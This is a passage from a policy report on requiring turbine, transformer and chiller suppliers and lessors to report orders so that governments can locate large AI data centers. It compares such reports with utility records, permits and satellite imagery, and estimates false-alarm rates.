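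Each party should file directly with the regulator instead of passing the answer back to the manufacturer. Siemens Energy does not need to know who Applied Digital's tenants are, and Applied Digital would probably object to telling it. Direct filing also means that the party that gives a false answer is the one penalized for it. The manufacturer would be responsible only for asking the question and reporting what it knew.

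Four reports for the B&W project would cost about $3,300 at the rate estimated for the federal data center survey. Tracing a private company's owners could cost several times that in legal fees. Since March 2025, American companies have not had to file their owners' names in a federal register, so officials can't look them up there.

Delay would be much more expensive than paperwork. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that an AI cloud can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or $2.7 million to $3.3 million a day for a 100 MW site. That is revenue, not profit, and an equipment check wouldn't necessarily hold up the whole site. Still, a regulator that held a transformer for a month while it traced a shell company could cost an honest developer tens of millions of dollars. Shipments should normally go ahead while officials check the answers, and the regulator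 should stop one only for a specific reason.

The same revenue estimate suggests that penalties would have to be large. SpaceX could be fined $6.1 million for building in Mississippi without permits, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX не смогла отделаться от иска NAACP по поводу загрязнения воздуха* (2026). If the 495 MW at Southaven earned revenue at SemiAnalysis's rate, the fine would equal less than half a day's revenue. A penalty that rose with the site's megawatts and the number of days without a report would be harder to treat as a business expense.

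### Split orders and smaller machines

Developers already buy gas turbines in stages, even with no reporting rule to avoid. Crusoe booked 10 from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova delivers 29 LM2500XPRESS aeroderivative gas turbine packages*. Eco DC's order grew from 10 to 30 within a year. Similar orders could fall below a reporting threshold that applied to each contract separately.

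The usual remedy is to add up linked orders, as the Additional Protocol does for graphite shipments over 12 months. For equipment, the period should be longer, perhaps three years, since Modine's agreement runs that long. Orders could count as linked if they share an address, an owner or a power plant.

Small machines make this more important. Wärtsilä, a Finnish engine maker, has sold more than 1.6 GW of engines to US data centers, according to Power Progress' *Data center debut for Wärtsilä 34SG engine* (2026). *INNIO secures major 2.3 GW order to power AI data centres* (Salmon, 2025) describes another order, for packs of equipment that the power provider VoltaGrid will install at one US project. *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order* (Dynamis and Baker Hughes, 2026) covers turbines that Dynamis will mount on mobile units for data centers and oil and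 gas sites. Kodiak Gas Services will supply a data center in West Texas for six years, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Kodiak Gas Services* (2026).

The table compares these purchases with two possible thresholds, one for a single machine and one for the total at a site. The unit sizes for Crusoe, Southaven, Dynamis, Wärtsilä and Kodiak are averages.

| Purchase | Units | Size of each | Total | Reported at 30 MW per unit? | Reported at 50 MW per site? |
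|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, from GE Vernova | 29 turbines | 34 MW | Almost 1 GW | Yes | Yes |
| VoltaGrid, from INNIO | 92 packs | 25 MW | 2.3 GW | No | Yes |
| xAI, at Southaven | At least 27 turbines | 18 MW | At least 495 MW | Probably not most of them | Yes |
| Dynamis, from Baker Hughes | 76 turbines | 17 MW | 1.3 GW | No | Only when Dynamis assigns them to a site |
| EdgeConneX, from Wärtsilä | 40 engines | 10 MW | 412 MW | No | Yes |
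| Kodiak, in West Texas | About 40 generators | 1.9 MW | 76 MW | No | Yes |

A site total works much better, but the regulator can calculate it only if someone reports the small units too. Makers could file a quarterly list of units above 1 MW with their delivery addresses, and software could add up the capacity at each address. Officials would review only addresses whose total passed 50 MW, which few ordinary buildings would reach.

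The rule would also have to count generating capacity regardless of technology. Base Electron's 1.2 GW project uses gas-fired boilers and steam turbines, so a list limited to gas turbines would leave out all of it. Lists of engines would also need to define a unit clearly, because a 25 MW pack presumably contains several engines.

Buyers of small machines can stay anonymous too. 2G Energy (2026), a German maker of small power plants, announced that a "confidential customer" had placed the company's largest order ever, for containerized generator sets totaling more than 100 MW.

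### Leased and relocated machines

Turbine leasing has grown from a sideline of the oil industry into a large business. Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-Q* (2026) values the company's equipment held for lease at $1.96 billion in March 2026, up from $1.07 billion three months earlier. Quarterly leasing revenue rose to $105 million from $39 million a year earlier. By November, Solaris had signed contracts worth more than $16 billion, according to Benzinga's *Solaris Energy Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). One of them provides 900 MW for 15 years to "a leading industrial and technology customer". Another provides more than 600 MW for 10 years to a "global technology firm", according to The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Signs 600 MW Power Contract, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026).

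A turbine maker that sells to a lessor can truthfully report the lessor as the buyer, so the law should treat the lessor as a supplier and make it report every site where its machines run for more than, say, 30 days. A lessor knows the address because it has to deliver, and usually maintain, the equipment. A lease of 10 or 15 years in practice sells the turbine's useful life, so there is little reason to regulate it more lightly than a sale.

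Lessors may be more useful to a regulator than manufacturers, because a lessor still owns the turbine and could take it back under a court order, much as a cloud company can cut off a customer. This advantage is smaller when the customer owns part of the lessor, as CTC Property owns part of Stateline.

Moving equipment is also routine. Dynamis has a mobile fleet of about 1.5 GW that has worked at more than 1,200 locations over nearly a decade, according to Rigzone's *Baker Hughes Books 1.3 GW Gas Turbine Order from Dynamis*. If each unit is about 35 MW, as the model name suggests, the fleet has about 43 units and each has worked at about 28 places on average, so the address on the original order would soon be out of date.

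A transfer record would deal with this the way vehicle registration does. The owner would file the serial number, the old address and the new one whenever it moved, sold, exported or scrapped a machine. Dynamis's fleet would need about 120 notices a year. If each took half an hour to 8.7 hours, they would cost roughly $6,000 to $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a company that buys gigawatts of turbines.

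There seem to be no reliable public figures for how many used turbines or large transformers change hands, or at what price. The supply of used turbines will probably grow as permanent plants replace temporary ones. xAI alone has promised to remove dozens of turbines. Those machines may go back to a lessor, to another site or to a company that rebuilds and resells them. Refurbishers should report the serial numbers of machines they take in and send out, and keep the original number when they replace a nameplate.

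Turbines can also change hands when a company that owns them is bought. Solaris paid about $470 million in cash, shares and debt for a company called Genco in early 2026, and the purchase seems to account for much of the growth in Solaris's equipment. Transfer rules would need to cover purchases of companies as well as machines. They would also need a starting inventory, since turbines already in use have no transfer record. Owners could register these turbines within a year, and service firms could refuse to work on unregistered ones after that.

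Large transformers are less of a resale concern because few would suit another site. Smaller units with common voltages are easier to resell, but the quarterly list could cover resales by dealers.

### Suppliers outside the rules

The long waits for turbines are already sending buyers to new suppliers. Customers worldwide ordered a record 38 GW of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, and the United States accounted for half, according to JP Morgan figures in UA.News' *China urges turbine makers to offer products to overseas data centers*. The same article reports that China's energy regulator has urged Chinese manufacturers to sell to data centers abroad.

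Some US buyers already order generating equipment from Chinese and Korean suppliers. Jereh, a Chinese oilfield equipment company, won a $341 million order for turbine generator sets from an unnamed US client in March 2026, its fifth such contract with American customers since November 2025 (Jiang, 2026, *China's Jereh wins $341 million North America data center power order*). South Korea's Doosan will supply seven 380 MW turbines to a US company it hasn't named, with deliveries starting in May 2029 (Enerdata, 2026, *Doosan Energy will supply 2.7 GW of gas turbines*). Because many honest buyers now use these suppliers, officials couldn't treat a Chinese or Korean turbine as a warning sign in itself.

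A country can apply these duties to foreign suppliers that sell into its market. Jereh signed its contract through a US subsidiary, which is subject to US law, and an importer such as Eco DC can file the report when a foreign maker has no local office. Customs officers could refuse entry to any listed machine without a report number, as they already can with pill presses.

A list of known manufacturers would go out of date quickly, however. The aircraft company Boom Supersonic has promised Crusoe 1.21 GW of turbines, and Baker Hughes is making the generators for them (Baker Hughes, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX has begun making its own turbine blades to get generators for xAI sooner. If a company builds its own turbine, there is no seller to report the sale, so the duty would have to fall on whoever starts up a power plant above the threshold, wherever the turbines came from.

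None of this helps with a site in a country with no reporting law, where no maker, importer or lessor would have to report Chinese equipment. China's participation would close most of that gap, at least for new machines.

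## What supplier reports would add to utility records and satellite images

A government can start looking for large data centers with utility records of who has asked for power, construction plans held by permit offices, and satellite images of the buildings. Whether a duty on equipment suppliers is worth the burden depends on what these sources miss.

### Satellite images of two known sites

For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst compared satellite images of two sites with statements about them from companies and local authorities. One site was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced on October 15, 2024. An image from the day before already showed its outline. One from May showed two fenced construction yards, but nobody would have had a reason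 to look there.

In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also went from promising to open by the third quarter of 2025 to saying it would finish an initial phase in December 2026. The later date fits the images much better.

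The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Two of its substations were about the same size, and the local utility had published the capacity of one, so the analyst inferred that the other could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans. The turbines could also be counted in images. Aerial photographs showed 35 in spring 2025, and a satellite image from that October showed 12, within the 15 that the permit allowed.

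In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The federation considers images poorly suited to finding data centers, because the halls can look like other large buildings. High-resolution pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one pass over Texas would cost about $10 million. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite show cleared land and new buildings, but their ten-meter pixels are too coarse to show the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data center.

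### Epoch AI's catalog

Epoch AI has used images to build a public catalog of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, staff usually get their leads from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. They then look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

To estimate a site's power, Epoch counts the cooling units and the fans on them. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch expects its estimates of computing power demand to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentified equipment can produce much larger errors. Epoch's estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 GW because its staff had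 mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Epoch AI's catalog of data centers has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites in November 2025. By September 2026 the catalog had 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). On December 3 it listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computing and an estimated 46 percent of the world's capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent (Epoch AI).

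The half missing from Epoch's data isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Epoch also says many data centers below 100 MW escape notice. Supplier reports could help identify those smaller sites, because a 60 MW site still needs large transformers even without press coverage.

A site's power capacity is a poor guide to its computing capacity, whatever the source of the figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger gets about 40 percent as much computing from each megawatt, if Epoch has guessed its chips correctly. An official who knew only Horinger's transformer orders and assumed it used the newest Nvidia chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about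 two and a half.

### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a data center of each size looks like from outside. The last column assumes that nobody tries to hide the data center.

| Computing capacity | Power | What shows outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of about 2,000 square meters | Mostly |
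| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much less reliably |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

Cooling towers are a useful clue to a 10 MW data center because few small buildings have them. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

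The 10 MW limit comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to judge whether pictures show a data center. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they based their threshold on only this analysis.

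Clymer's result is compatible with the federation's pessimism. His test measured how often the program recognizes a data center in a picture of one, but a national search would also depend on how often it mistakes other buildings for data centers. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 addresses to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden data centers with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Infrared images may help find them because, as Scher and Thiergart note, a data center stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. The federation suggests trying HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 whose thermal images have pixels as small as 3.5 meters.

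### What utilities and permit offices already hold

A developer that wants 100 MW from the grid must apply to the utility with an address, a power level and a starting date. Engineers then study whether the lines can carry the load. A transformer maker needs the details of that connection before it starts work, so the utility usually learns about a grid-connected site before the maker does, or at about the same time.

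Texas strengthened this process in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. The law covers new customers of 75 MW or more that connect to the high-voltage network, unless the state's utility commission lowers the threshold. They must pay at least $100,000 for the connection study, show that they control the land and give details of large backup generators. They must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or drop this one. The law would cover the 100 MW site but not a 70 MW site. Its purpose is to protect the grid and other customers' bills, so customers don't have to disclose whose models the computers will run.

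The EU's annual reporting duty for data centers applies to sites as small as 500 kW, roughly enough power for 500 H100s, so it would cover many sites that satellites miss. Each operator files the site's location, floor area, computing power, and energy and water use in a European database by May 15. But the figures describe the previous year, so a data center that opened in January 2027 would normally file its first report in May 2028. The duty also exempts sites used only for defense or civil protection, and the public sees only totals.

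Permit records often contain more information than utility records or satellite images. According to Epoch, data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the blueprints, address and owner. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity. Permit records also vary by place, and many governments don't put them online.

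Outsiders have more trouble than officials finding planned data centers. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy project tracker Cleanview, explains that there is no downloadable public queue of American data center projects, and that developers hide behind holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still found more than 500 planned sites. A government could do better by requiring utilities to hand over their lists of projects.

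A running site's electricity use is weak evidence that it is a data center, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. The official energy surveys discussed earlier can distinguish these uses, but their secrecy rules would prevent an AI regulator from seeing the answers.

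### Five points of comparison

The table compares the sources for a new site of about 100 MW. The cost of a supplier report is the range estimated earlier from the two federal energy surveys.

| Source | How early | How precise | Who must cooperate | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility and grid records | Often years before opening | Address, megawatts, applicant | Utilities | Sites that make their own power | Low, since the records exist |
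| Permits | Usually before construction | Address, generators, sometimes blueprints | Local offices | Places with poor records, owners who build without a permit | Mostly staff time |
| Satellite images | When land clearing starts | Layout, and power within a factor of about 1.4 | Nobody | Small, underground or disguised sites | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a picture |
| Annual energy reports | After opening | Measured energy use | Operators | Operators who don't file, military sites | Low for each site |
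| Supplier reports | About two years or more before delivery of large units | Rating and stated address | Makers, importers and lessors | Small units, reused equipment, unreported foreign sales | About $50 to $3,800 a report, without end-user checks |

Although supplier reports aren't clearly the best source on any of the five points, they don't depend on the developer's dealings with a utility or permit office. Their main advantage is therefore that they provide a separate record when the utility and permit office have no information or have been given false information.

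Supplier reports would also tell analysts where to point a satellite. Epoch's experience in Mississippi suggests that even a rough location can be enough. *The New York Times* had reported on Amazon data centers in the state, and once Epoch's staff knew that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the county and quickly recognized the buildings. A register could therefore still be useful if it gave analysts only the county, to protect the developer's plans. But Epoch already knew what Amazon's buildings looked like, and Amazon wasn't disguising them.

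### An open site on the grid

If the 100 MW data center connects to the grid in the ordinary way, the utility probably has an application for the same address by the time the transformer maker files a report. Permits follow, and the first bulldozers are visible in free satellite images. A supplier report would give the government almost no new information about where the site is or how large it will be.

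Supplier reports could help show which proposed data centers are likely to be built. Developers sometimes ask several utilities for the same power and build in only one place. Texas applicants have to disclose only their other requests in Texas, so a developer could have another pending in Oklahoma. A firm transformer order for one site would be good evidence that the project there will go ahead. Grid planners would value this evidence more than an AI regulator would, and it would be weaker for developers who buy many transformers before choosing sites.

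### A site with its own turbines

A developer that generates its own power may not need a utility connection at first, although Epoch says almost all such sites eventually connect to the grid. The utility could therefore have no record of the site for the first year or more of computing. That would leave the air permit, which the operator may not have, and the gas supplier's records.

The Memphis turbines were easy to count only after they arrived, but the maker or lessor knew about them earlier. If the law had required a report before delivery, officials could have compared the planned number with the permit before anyone turned them on. Supplier reports would add the most at sites like this one, if they cover rented machines.

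### A state's secret site

A government hiding a data center controls utilities, permit offices and reports from domestic suppliers, so foreign inspectors would have only satellites, intelligence and whatever foreign suppliers reported. Satellites are the only source in the table that works without anyone's cooperation. Drones and aircraft capture more detail, but the state can close its airspace.

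A state that put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed could manage the power and cooling, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The site would need 150 to 200 MW, and existing submarine cables carry far more. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, interruptions came about every three hours over 54 days, and many common faults require someone to reseat a part or clean a cable by hand.

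For this site, a register of transformers and chillers would cover the wrong companies. Seawater would cool the site, so it wouldn't need chillers. The capsules would have to come from yards that can build large pressure hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cable. Commercial ships carry tracking transponders. Reports from cable layers would probably be more useful than those from transformer makers, though an offshore wind farm could need a similar cable.

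Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory. It could then use ordinary transformers. Reports from foreign suppliers would help only if the state imported those transformers under an address that inspectors could check.

### How many warnings would be real

Even with good reports, most flagged orders will be false alarms when undeclared sites are rare. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates for equipment orders. Suppose suppliers report 1,000 large orders a year, of which two serve undeclared AI sites. A filter checks for warning signs, such as a new company with no trading history or an order that doesn't fit the stated use, and flags 90 percent of the orders for undeclared sites and 10 percent of the rest.

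On average, the filter flags 1.8 real cases (90 percent of 2) and 99.8 honest orders (10 percent of 998) a year. That is about 102 flags, more than 98 percent of them false.

The first two rows of the table differ only in the share of honest orders that the filter flags. The other rows each change one more assumption.

| Assumption | Real cases flagged | Honest orders flagged | Share of flags that are real |
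|---|---|---|---|
| Order reports alone, 10 percent of honest orders flagged | 1.8 | 99.8 | 1.8 percent |
| End-user checks cut honest flags to 1 percent | 1.8 | 10.0 | 15 percent |
| End-user checks, but careful buyers fool the filter half the time | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9 percent |
| Order reports alone, for 10,000 orders of all sizes with the same two sites | 1.8 | 999.8 | 0.2 percent |

The last row shows the risk of a broad list. Adding every chiller, generator and small transformer could multiply the honest orders by a much larger factor than the suspicious ones. Totaling the equipment at each address before applying the filter would offset some of that difference.

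Order reports without a KYC duty would therefore be too weak to justify stopping a shipment. Holding every flagged order would delay about 55 honest buyers for each undeclared site, compared with five or six after end-user checks. The reports would still justify a simple inquiry. A hundred flags a year is about two a week, and a small office could check each address against permits, utility records and a recent satellite image.

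Those lookups could do much of what the end-user checks do. If they cleared 90 percent of the flagged honest orders and kept 90 percent of the flagged real ones, about 14 percent of the remaining flags would be real, almost the same as with KYC. This assumes that the lookups and the filter make different mistakes, but a buyer with a well-prepared cover story would try to fool both. The lookups also work poorly just after an order, when there may be no permit or visible construction yet. At that stage, only the buyer and seller can supply evidence.

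Officials could limit the cost by requiring full end-user checks only for flagged orders. At 40 hours each, the high estimate used earlier, checking all 1,000 orders would cost about $3.8 million a year, and checking only the 102 flagged orders would cost about $390,000. Sellers would still have to keep basic records on every buyer so they had information to hand over. The filter would miss 10 percent of undeclared sites, an average of one over five years, because nobody would examine the orders it passed.
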